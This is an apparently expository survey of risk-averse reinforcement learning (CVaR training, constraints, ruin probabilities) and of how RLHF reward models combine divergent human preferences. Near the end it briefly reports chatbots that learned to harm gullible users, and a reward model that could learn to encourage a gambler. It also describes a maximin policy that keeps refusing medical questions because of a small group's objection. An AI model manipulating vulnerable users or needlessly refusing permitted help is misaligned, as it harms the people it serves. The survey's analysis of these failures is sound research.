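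In the example, a target of 100 works. A has an expected shortfall of 0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,100 = 15 and B has one of 20, so the agent chooses A, as planned. If the agent had already earned 50, it would need only 50 more. A's expected shortfall would then be 12.5 and B's would be zero, so the agent would choose B. A policy without the running total as an input could not choose differently in these two situations.

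Muni and colleagues identify two practical problems with this method. The agent receives no reward until the run ends, when it is penalized for the whole shortfall. With discounting, the equation that defines the value of each state also has a useless solution in which every value is zero. They fix both problems by rewarding the agent at each step for the change in its shortfall. An agent that is 100 short of its target and earns 30 gets a reward of 30, but earnings beyond the target add no reward. One training run then covers all risk levels, since each level corresponds to a different starting target.

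A popular alternative called the dual decomposition, proposed in 2015, stores a risk level in the state instead of the running total. Risk levels lie between 0 and 1, so they are easier to divide into a grid. In the example the agent starts at 5%. The opponent multiplies the probability of the bad branch by 20, which raises the risk level there to 100%. CVaR at 100% is the mean, so the agent correctly chooses A. But in 2023 other researchers published counterexamples in which the method picks the wrong policy.

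Godbout and Durand have since traced the failure to the step-by-step calculation, which lets the opponent set new risk levels in each state while the policy's actions depend on those levels. The result matches the true CVaR only if all these risk levels correspond to a single reweighting of complete runs. For some policies no such set of levels exists, and the calculation overstates how safe the policy is. Godbout and Durand also construct a problem in which no single policy based on the stored risk level is best for every starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

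### Whether a different reward would do

All this is necessary for CVaR because the designer cannot get the same behaviour by rewriting the reward, even if the reward depends on the whole history. CVaR violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which says that mixing the same third option into both choices should not change their ranking. CVaR at 5% ranks B above A, but it ranks A above B once a 95% chance of 200 is mixed into both. This reversal is why the agent in the example changed its plan. No expected sum of rewards can reproduce that ranking, and rewriting the reward can help only after the designer has fixed the target.

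The entropic measure satisfies the four axioms. Bowling and colleagues note that the reward can then always be the change that the latest event makes to the utility of the whole history. The agent may have to remember all of that history, though for exponential utility the running total is enough.

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a limit on the risk preferences these rewards can express. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories by return in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Exponential, logarithmic, power and quadratic utilities are nonlinear functions of return, so no Markov reward can produce any of them.

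The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including impossible ones in which wealth jumps without a bet. It therefore does not contradict the coin toss, where rewarding the change in log wealth worked. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a designer who knows which trajectories can occur may be able to do more. The resulting reward is specific to that environment, like the learned transformations in the previous section.

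They also consider agents with several rewards, such as one for speed and one for safety. If a single Markov reward can rank all policies as desired, so can a weighted sum of the separate rewards, a result they compare to Harsanyi's theorem. Outside trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express maximin, which ranks policies by their lowest score on any reward. It also cannot express the goal of maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another.

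Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem with constraints to a violation of the independence axiom. For example, suppose a policy's expected cost must not exceed 1. Policy P earns 10 at a cost of 2, and policy Q earns 5 at a cost of 1, so only Q is allowed. Then replace each policy with a coin toss between it and doing nothing. The toss with P earns 5 on average at an expected cost of 1, and the toss with Q earns 2.5 at an expected cost of 0.5. Both are allowed, so the toss with P is preferred, which reverses the original ranking.

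These results concern the ranking of all policies. A designer may only need one particular policy to rank highest, and Skalse and Abate show that some Markov reward achieves this for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. But finding that reward may require already knowing the policy, and an agent that never quite reaches the optimum also needs a reward that ranks imperfect policies correctly. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that check whether a Markov reward can capture a given task and construct one if it can.

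### Learning from the worst runs

The standard way to train for static CVaR is to let the agent complete $N$ runs, keep the worst fraction $\alpha$ and adjust the policy using only those. If $R_i$ is the return of run $i$, $\hat q$ is the estimated quantile and $\nabla\log\pi(\tau_i)$ is the change in the policy that would make run $i$ more likely, the update is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau_i).$$

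At $\alpha=5\%$, the update discards 95% of the runs. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) describes two further problems. The factor $R_i-\hat q$ is never positive, so training makes the actions in bad runs less likely but never directly reinforces those in good runs. Researchers call this "blindness to success". If all the worst runs score the same, for example because every failed run ends at the same time limit, the factor is zero and the agent learns nothing.

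Disasters may also be missing from the data. In a batch of 20 runs of option A, there is an 82% chance that none loses 1,000. The worst 5% of the batch is a single run, and in 36% of batches even that run pays 100, which makes A look better than B. The estimated CVaR averages about −146, while the true value is −200. Even a batch of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of missing a one-in-10,000 disaster, and with perfect data such a disaster would still make up only one part in 500 of the worst 5%.

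One remedy is to simulate dangerous situations more often than they would occur, but this requires control over the randomness in the environment. Another is to begin with the ordinary objective and lower $\alpha$ gradually. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) combines this gradual lowering with a soft penalty at each step, for problems where the agent decides when to stop. Mead and colleagues caution that an agent that learns the risky policy first may never leave it.

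Their own method, Return Capping, keeps all the runs but counts any return above a cap $C$ as exactly $C$. The agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[\min(R,C)]$. If $C$ equals the $\alpha$-quantile under the best CVaR policy, this problem has the same solution as maximising CVaR. The agent can now learn from good runs how to reach the cap, but it gains nothing from exceeding it. Without discounting, the reward for each step is the one Muni and colleagues later derived from the shortfall.

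The right cap is unknown in advance, so the algorithm estimates it during training and never lets it fall below a minimum set by the designer. Mead and colleagues tested this in a maze where the short path to the goal leads past a guard. The guard is there 20% of the time and then costs the agent 32 points on average, twice the reward for reaching the goal. They trained each method six times for CVaR at 5%:

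| Method | Learned the safe path | Learned the short path | Never learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return Capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO on the worst 5% of runs | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Standard CVaR update | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The choice of minimum cap mattered a lot. In the mazes, setting it to the theoretically correct value made the results worse, because the agents learned the short path first and stopped exploring before they found the safe one.

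Luo and Delage add a second training signal, based on quantiles. CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail, and an agent can learn a quantile step by step from all its runs, including the good ones. They trained each method ten times in each environment, with only 20 runs per update. In their maze, the standard method failed, Return Capping earned high returns but did not always find the safe path, and the new method found it reliably. In a version of Lunar Lander where landing on the right brought a large random bonus or penalty, only the new method landed on the left almost every time by the end of training. They have not proved that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point.

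These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about one-in-10,000 disasters, because in each test the researchers placed the danger themselves and made it common enough to appear in a small batch.

### Limits on cost and on the probability of ruin

Instead of changing the objective, a designer can add a constraint. Constrained reinforcement learning usually maximises expected return while keeping an expected cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit $d$. The standard method turns the limit into a price $\lambda$:

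$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d\big).$$

Training raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. The designer has to decide how many collisions are acceptable, but doesn't have to guess how many points a collision is worth.

A limit on expected cost has the same weakness as expected return. A certain cost of 1 and a 1% chance of a cost of 100 both have an expected cost of 1. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) therefore limit CVaR in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. At the 5% level, CVaR is the average cost in the worst 5% of cases, which is 1 for the certain cost and 20 for the gamble. They apply CVaR to the rewards at individual steps, not to the total for a run, so many good steps do not average out a few terrible ones. Their method can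 use existing algorithms such as PPO, and it reduced violations in standard simulations. The proof that it solves the original problem requires, among other things, that some policy satisfies the limits by some margin.

If ruin is an absorbing state, the designer can limit its probability directly, without new theory. If the cost is 1 when a run ends in ruin and 0 otherwise, the expected undiscounted cost is the probability of ruin. CVaR adds little here, because at the 5% level it only multiplies a ruin probability below 5% by 20.

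Choosing the period the limit covers is harder. If each episode carries a probability $p$ of ruin, the chance of ruin at some point in $n$ episodes is $1-(1-p)^n$. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per episode becomes a risk of about 63% over 10,000 episodes.

| Risk per episode | 100 episodes | 10,000 episodes | 1,000,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
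| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

To keep one robot's risk of loss over 10,000 trips at 1%, the risk per trip has to be about 1 in a million. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million trips without a loss.

An agent that faces the same risk of ruin in every episode, however small, is certain to be ruined eventually, but it may survive indefinitely if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk is 1% in the first episode and halves in each later one, the total risk stays below 2% however long the agent runs. A designer can treat this total as a budget for the agent's whole life, and each risk the agent takes uses up part of it.

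The strictest constraint rules out ruin in every run. The designer marks the ruinous states, then marks any state in which every available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this until no more states qualify. The agent may then take only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. The designer needs a complete list of what could happen, but no probabilities. This works well for avoidable disasters, such as deleting the only copy of a file, but fails when every useful action carries some risk. A self-driving car, for example, could not make any journey, because every journey could end in a crash. Maximising the worst outcome would not help, for the same reason.

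A related rule is that the agent must always be *able* to return to where it started. Skalse and Abate show that a designer who knows the environment can turn this rule into an ordinary reward, but that no single reward expresses it in every environment, because a reward depends on what the agent does rather than what it could do.

### Safe exploration and the price of caution

An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is disastrous by taking it. Constraints don't solve this, because the penalty weight $\lambda$ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. In a simulator the violations do no harm, but the simulator may understate the danger. Skalse and Abate suggest telling an agent trained in one to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state, as well as the unsafe states themselves. In the real world, the designer can start from a policy already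 known to be safe and allow only small departures from it, or have the agent ask a person before it tries something unfamiliar, as Plaut and colleagues propose.

Risk-averse training can also make an agent too cautious. Mead and colleagues trained agents on a betting game with 16 tokens, six rounds and an 80% chance of winning each bet. Betting everything every time multiplies the expected number of tokens by 1.6 a round, but leaves the player with nothing in 74% of games. Agents trained with the standard CVaR method learned to bet nothing, which avoids all losses. But the best policy for CVaR at 20% does bet, and agents trained with Return Capping came closer to it. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with PPO on the worst runs learned to land on the safe side, but so conservatively that their scores stopped improving.

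Measuring risk over too short a period can also make an agent too cautious. CVaR at 5% favours B for a single episode. Over 10,000 independent episodes, B earns 800,000, while A averages 850,000 overall and about 827,000 in the worst 5% of cases. The same risk measure therefore favours A when applied to the total. The preference switches from B to A somewhere above 2,000 episodes.

That calculation assumes the agent can lose 1,000 and carry on. If the loss stops the agent permanently, A's expected total can never exceed 8,500, and B has the higher expected total over 14 or more episodes.

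## Combining the preferences of different people in a reward model

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users are 1 unit of welfare better off with response X than with response Y, and the other 10% are 50 units worse off. Giving everyone X instead of Y lowers average welfare by 4.1 units, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1. But if annotators resemble users and each chooses the response that is better for them, X wins 90% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula turns odds of nine to one into a score difference of ln 9, so the reward model scores X about 2.2 higher than Y, and training moves the chatbot towards X.

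Both Harsanyi and Rawls would choose Y. Standard RLHF therefore doesn't maximise average welfare, which is a more basic fault than ignoring how unevenly welfare is distributed. If the minority lost 0.5 instead of 50, the annotators would make the same choices, although X would then raise average welfare by 0.85.

Real annotators are less consistent, and they make more mistakes when little is at stake, so their mistakes carry some information. If each person's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, members of the majority would pick X 73% of the time and members of the minority would almost always pick Y. X would still win 66% of the comparisons and score about 0.65 higher than Y.

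### Pooled comparisons as a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when people's choices depend on something missing from its input, such as who they are. They proved that if developers compare all pairs of responses equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count, an old voting rule. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of winning against the others:

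$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\text{average over all other responses } b \text{ of } P(a \text{ beats } b).$$

Training raises a response's score when the response wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it when the response wins less often. When training converges, each response's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, so responses with higher average win rates get higher scores.

With only two responses, this is a majority vote. With more, the ranking of X and Y can depend on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose developers add nine other responses. 90% of people rank X first, Y second and the others below them, while the remaining 10% rank Y first and X last. X wins 90% of its comparisons. Y beats X only 10% of the time but beats the other nine every time, for an average of 91%. The reward model therefore scores Y higher, although nobody has changed their mind about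 X or Y.

A Borda count in effect replaces each person's welfare with the response's position in that person's ranking. A response ranked last out of eleven counts the same whether it slightly annoys the person or ruins them.

The rule also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose the minority in fact ranks X second, just behind Y. Honest answers give X an average of 99%. If the minority falsely ranks X last, X falls to 90% and Y wins. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, and they would have to coordinate across randomly chosen pairs. A developer that trains on users' ratings is more vulnerable to this manipulation, since any organised group of users can submit ratings.

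Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that if people's opinions vary in the same way for every response, pooling their preferences produces scores that rank responses by average welfare. Pooling can go wrong when some responses divide people much more than others. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. That makes things slightly better for most users and much worse for those who can't afford college without the grant.

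A better algorithm can't solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons don't always determine which response has the highest average welfare. They suggest detecting the disagreement instead, with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion each annotator had used. Differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in predicted scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the researchers trained on each half alone, so the model's predictions reflected the conflict.

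They then ranked responses by a score near the bottom of each range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One version of the new method did so 13% of the time and was only slightly less accurate on helpfulness. However, the method lowers the score of any response that divides people, and it still doesn't measure which side has more to lose.

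### The worst case for average welfare

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average welfare a method can lose by learning only from users' comparisons of responses. They assume that each user's welfare $u$ from a response lies between 0 and 1, and that the user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(s\,(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $s$ measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. A method's distortion is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average welfare they could have had.

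If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(s)=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

however many users take part.

| Reliability $s$ | How often a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, $D(s)$ | Upper limit for RLHF with no penalty for drift, $D(s)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
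| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as people become more reliable, because reliable choices show which response someone prefers but not by how much. If people in the opening example picked a response worth 1 unit more only 52% of the time, the pooled comparisons would correctly favour Y.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons contain no information about which response is best. Let $s=10$, and suppose 4.8% of users get a welfare of 1 from one special response and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets nothing from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every response wins half of its comparisons against every other. The special response gives five times the average welfare of the others, but a method that uses only the comparisons can do no better than chance at identifying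 it.

An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, gives the best possible guarantee on average welfare. It drops the scores and searches for a policy that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons. The policy with the highest average welfare is one of those rivals, so the learned policy's average welfare can't be much lower.

RLHF can do far worse when the trained model has to stay close to its starting model. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three responses, again using $s$ for reliability. Most users get 1 from response C, $1/s$ from A and nothing from B, while a tiny minority likes only B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. With $s=10$, a minority of two users in 10,000 is enough to make B beat C slightly more often than A does, so the reward model scores B above A. If the starting model almost never writes C, the penalty for drift keeps the trained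 model from writing it too, and the trained model writes B instead of A. Average welfare is then 0.0002, whereas A would have given about 0.1.

This disaster depends on a mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those the model can write. Developers often use the starting model to generate the responses being compared, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. Their results are also worst cases, not estimates of what happens in practice. Even the best guarantee concerns only the average. In the opening example, Nash learning would still choose X because X wins 90% of the vote.

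### Training for the worst-off group

If developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can train a separate reward model for each group. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Their policy maximises the reward of whichever group has the lowest:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

With the true welfare changes as rewards, this objective picks Y in the opening example. But reward-model scores have no natural zero, so adding 100 to all the minority's scores would represent their preferences equally well. The majority would then be the worst-off group under both responses, and the objective would pick X. A designer must therefore fix a common zero, for instance by giving each group a reward of 0 for the starting model's typical response. "Worst-off" then means "has gained least from training",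 which is not the same as having the worst life or suffering the worst harm.

The method also takes a lot of compute and can be unstable. According to *MPO* (2025), it takes so much compute because it involves training several reward models on top of the reinforcement learning, and it is unstable because competing objectives are hard to balance.

Reward models can also be less accurate for small groups. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, point out that each group's reward model is trained only on that group's comparisons. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the model for a group that supplies 1% of the data has about ten times the error it would have if the group had supplied all the data. Training may then prioritize this group based on an inaccurate model of its preferences.

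To address this, the researchers let the groups share part of the reward model. One layer learns from everyone's comparisons which features of a response matter, such as its length or tone, and each group then gets its own weights for those features. They tested this with simulated groups. In a film-review task, the majority wanted short text, while the minority gave a positive tone a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. In a maths task, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, with the rest going to brevity for the majority and to detailed, question-by-question explanations for the minority. The table gives the minority's average score.

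| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths, so limited data lowered the minority's scores considerably under both methods. The review results fit the theory well, with sharing helping most when the minority was smallest, although the researchers had given both groups a preference for brevity, which suits their method. The maths results were less consistent, as MaxMin-RLHF did worse with 5% than with 1% and beat the shared version at 15% and 20%. When a group supplies enough data, sharing with people who want the opposite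 may do more harm than good.

Group-robust preference optimisation, which Ramesh and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no reward models. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons and minimises the largest loss of any group:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;L_g(\pi).$$

The loss $L_g$ is high when the policy predicts group $g$'s choices badly, which makes the method vulnerable to noise. At the start of training, every group has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If one group clicks at random, no policy can get that group's loss below 0.69, and favouring either response in a pair raises it. So if the random clickers judge the same pairs as everyone else, the largest loss is lowest when the policy doesn't change. A designer can avoid this by measuring each group's loss against the lowest loss possible for that group.

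An extreme group can dictate the result in a similar way. Suppose 1% of annotators object to any answer about medicine. As long as they have the lowest reward, a maximin policy will keep refusing medical questions, however much this harms the other 99%. The objective also gives every group a reason to exaggerate its complaints. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who criticise pooling for underweighting strong preferences, warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. One answer is to guarantee each group a minimum and then maximise the average. Another is to decide beforehand which demands don't count, but somebody has to make that decision because it can't be derived from the comparison data.

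With a reward model for each group and a common scale, a designer can also use any of the welfare functions between the average and the minimum. Some methods try to avoid choosing one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, calculate how the policy would have to change to improve each objective, and combine these changes into one that improves them all. They used this to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, but it could apply to groups of people too. It would make improvements that nobody opposes until none were left. It can't help in the opening example, because any move between X and Y makes somebody worse off.

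### How developers find the groups

Real annotators aren't already sorted into groups. Grouping them by demographic labels can put people who disagree sharply in the same group, even when they match on every recorded trait. The alternative is to have an algorithm group people by their choices.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues tested this with 60 simulated raters in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026). Twenty raters preferred concise answers, twenty preferred detailed ones and twenty preferred technical ones. They made 971 comparisons and followed these preferences in 80% to 85% of cases. The researchers grouped the raters into three clusters by the content and length of the answers they preferred, and trained a small reward model for each cluster.

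| | One pooled reward model | One reward model per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Best-served group | 56.2% | 73.1% |
| Worst-served group | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Gap | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling preferences lets the majority dominate, but their study is weak evidence for this. The three groups were the same size, so there was no majority. The pooled model did worse than a coin toss, which suggests that it had learned almost nothing, and any working model would have looked good beside it. The study also never used a reward model to train a chatbot. Its most useful result may be how hard it was to recover the groups. The clusters matched the true groups at 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the researchers had built the groups to be distinct.

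Sometimes it isn't clear what a group has in common. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, studied 1,300 emotional-support conversations in which the person seeking help rated the supporter from one to five stars. For their first analysis, they put people in the majority if more than 60% of their ratings were four or five stars, and in the minority otherwise. Both groups preferred emotional responses, such as reassurance, to practical ones, such as suggestions. The majority gave high ratings to 94% of emotional responses and 91% of practical ones, compared with 44% and 33% for the minority. The minority may have different tastes, but they may also have had worse problems or less skilful supporters.

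To form groups without a cut-off, Fu and colleagues trained two copies of a model. They assigned each person to the copy that predicted that person's conversations better, retrained both copies on their new groups, and repeated this ten times. The procedure always produces two groups, whether or not the population has two.

Random noise in people's choices can look like a minority preference. If X beats Y in 70% of comparisons, 30% of people may firmly prefer Y, or everyone may find the choice difficult and pick Y 30% of the time. With one comparison per person, both cases produce the same data. A developer can distinguish them by asking the same people several times, since members of a real minority will keep choosing Y. This costs more, but without it, a method meant to protect minorities may treat random errors as minority preferences.

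### Several reward models without groups

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do without groups altogether. They train a small set of reward models whose votes match the annotators' votes. If 70% of annotators prefer X to Y, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score X higher. Training minimises the average of

$$\big(\text{share of reward models preferring } y_1-\text{share of annotators preferring } y_1\big)^2.$$

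The reward models here differ because people disagree. In ensembles that guard against error, they differ because the data leave the right score uncertain.

Halpern and colleagues train the models one at a time. The first learns to predict the split among annotators, and each later one learns whatever the earlier ones still get wrong. After each addition, the researchers readjust the weights. They trained eight models on each of four datasets, three with human annotators and one with simulated ones. Two to four models were enough to beat the lowest possible error of a single model that always picks the same option from a given pair. That is an easy target, because such a model must have an error of at least 0.09 on any pair that splits people 70–30. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 70–30 split, but it can't represent the different points of view behind it.

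The set of models also cannot recover the annotators' true points of view, because many different populations produce the same percentages. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim only to match the votes. They also want to exclude extreme reward models, and they prove that a developer can remove those that disagree most with the population without losing much accuracy. But this might remove models that should be kept. On questions like the choice between X and Y, a reward model that represents the endangered 10% disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 90% of the time, so the filter would keep it only if the minority agreed with everyone else on most other questions.

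A developer still has to decide how to use the models. Halpern and colleagues train a policy for each model and suggest showing users several answers, letting them choose a policy, or picking a policy at random in proportion to its weight. Picking at random reproduces the population's variety, but it does little for a minority that needs a particular answer. In the opening example, the 10% would still receive X nine times out of ten.

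### Different responses for different people

A chatbot can respond differently to people with different preferences. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that takes into account which groups a user belongs to. The groups may overlap, so one user can be a student, a parent and a beginner. After training, no fixed mixture of responses should be much more popular than the policy within any group. Each group then gets the best possible distortion guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population, measured against what would have been best for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, the distortion approaches 1.

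The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used separate ratings to measure welfare. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under the new method. The best single choice for that group would therefore have given it 28% more welfare than it got under Nash learning and 8% more than it got under the new method.

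The guarantee covers only groups that the designer names in advance, and its strength depends on how many comparisons each group provides. If a group makes up 1% of users, estimating its preferences as precisely as those of the whole population takes roughly 100 times as much total data.

To compare the remedies, suppose the chatbot in the opening example could also give a compromise answer, Z. Compared with Y, Z leaves the majority 0.8 better off and the minority 1 worse off. Assume that the designer somehow knows these amounts.

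| Method | Response | Change in average welfare, compared with Y | Change for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model or Nash learning | X | −4.1 | −50 |
| Highest average welfare | Z | +0.62 | −1 |
| Worst-off group first | Y | 0 | 0 |
| Calibrated reward models, picked at random | X 90% of the time, otherwise Y | −3.7 | −45 |
| A different response for each group | X for the majority, Y for the minority | +0.9 | 0 |

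The last row is the best for everyone, but only if the chatbot recognises which group each person belongs to. If it mistakes more than about 6% of the minority for members of the majority, giving everyone Z is better on average. At 18%, the gain over Y disappears. The clusters in Gopinadh and colleagues' experiment were far less accurate than this requires.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for adapting models to individuals. Gârbacea claims that pooling preferences trains a model for an average user who doesn't exist, and that personalisation helps people with unusual tastes without disadvantaging anyone else. Gârbacea answers the objection about expense by pointing to methods that adjust only a small part of a model for each user. One existing system can serve thousands of these adjustments from a single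 graphics processor. Gârbacea also responds to the objection that preferences are unstable, arguing that some are stable, such as a liking for plain language, and that a model can learn which ones depend on the situation.

The most serious objection is that some users want something harmful. A reward model fitted to a compulsive gambler may learn to reward encouragement to gamble. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot harmed gullible users once it could distinguish them from other users, and a detailed personal profile would make them much easier to identify. Gârbacea replies that pooling preferences also manipulates people, by pushing them all towards the same norms, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Pushing people towards the same norms is harmful, but much less so than helping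 someone gamble away their savings.

Gârbacea's better reply is to limit what a model may adapt. It could freely adjust its tone, length and level of detail to the user. Sensitive subjects and vulnerable users would need safeguards, and accuracy and safety would stay the same for everybody. Gârbacea also puts content that could harm the user in the category that must not vary. Designers need that rule because the proposal separates its categories mainly by whether a behaviour affects other people, and the gambler's losses are largely his own. Under the rule, a chatbot can explain the odds in whatever style the gambler likes, but it can't learn to recommend another bet because he enjoys hearing it.

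### Unmet preferences and ruinous outcomes

Hardly any of these experiments involve a loss like the minority's 50 units. The worst-served people got a coffee they liked less, a film review in the wrong tone or a maths solution that was too short. These unmet preferences matter, especially when the same people lose out every time. But raising a minority's style score from 0.59 to 0.69 does not show that a method can prevent a ruinous outcome. The Pell Grant case comes closer to such an outcome, but it is a thought experiment.

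The two problems also appear differently in the data. People with an unmet preference know what they want and vote for it, so a developer who looks for disagreement can find them, but people whom a response would ruin may not know that it would. The opening example assumes that the endangered 10% recognise the danger and choose Y. If they liked X as much as everyone else did, X would win every comparison. The developer would then find no disagreement and no dissatisfied group to put first, and a personalised model would also learn to give the 10% X.

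A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant will not mark down an answer for leaving it out, and someone in a manic episode may give top ratings to a chatbot that agrees with them. To find harms that don't show up in ratings, a developer needs evidence about what happened to people afterwards, or the judgement of someone who understands the risk, such as a financial-aid adviser or a psychiatrist. If that evidence shows that a response does serious harm, the number of users who preferred it should not decide whether the chatbot gives it.

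## Protecting against a language model's worst responses and against reward-model error

A harmful response can be popular, so some developers score harm separately from helpfulness. A cost model predicts how harmful each response is, and training maximises the reward while limiting the cost. How well this prevents the worst responses depends on what the developer limits and how accurate the scores are.

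### A limit on average harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach to RLHF in *Safe RLHF*. Their crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm, then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, but only 62% when they had to give a single overall preference.

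The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings and the cost model from the harmlessness rankings. Rankings alone don't give scores a meaningful zero, but the safety labels do, because training pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and that of safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues first wrote down a strict goal, which was to maximise expected reward with

$$c(x,y)\le 0\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y.$$

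Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible response, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]+d\le 0.$$

The designer chooses $d$ to make the limit stricter or looser. Training adjusts the weight on cost automatically, as in other constrained reinforcement learning.

"Safe RLHF" applied its method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and searched for new harmful prompts before the second and third rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful.

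That is a large improvement, but the average limit permits far more harm than the strict one. Suppose every safe response has a cost of −6 and every severely harmful one has a cost of 20. With $d=0$, a model can meet the average limit even if 23% of its responses are severely harmful, since 0.77 × −6 + 0.23 × 20 is about zero. If the cost of its safe responses falls to −12, 37% of its responses can be severely harmful. Yet a model whose responses all have a cost of 0.1, just above zero, breaks the average limit.

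A penalty of 1 for harmful responses and 0 for the rest would prevent this offsetting, but it would treat an insult the same as advice that gets someone killed.

### Adding statistical confidence

A model that meets the limit in training may exceed it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

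1. Set some of the prompts aside for a final test.
2. Train on the rest with a stricter limit, under which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the threshold.
3. Generate responses to the reserved prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is below the threshold, release the model. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

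The paper proves that the chance of releasing a model whose true average cost is too high is at most $\delta$, which the developer chooses. The proof assumes that the test average is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.
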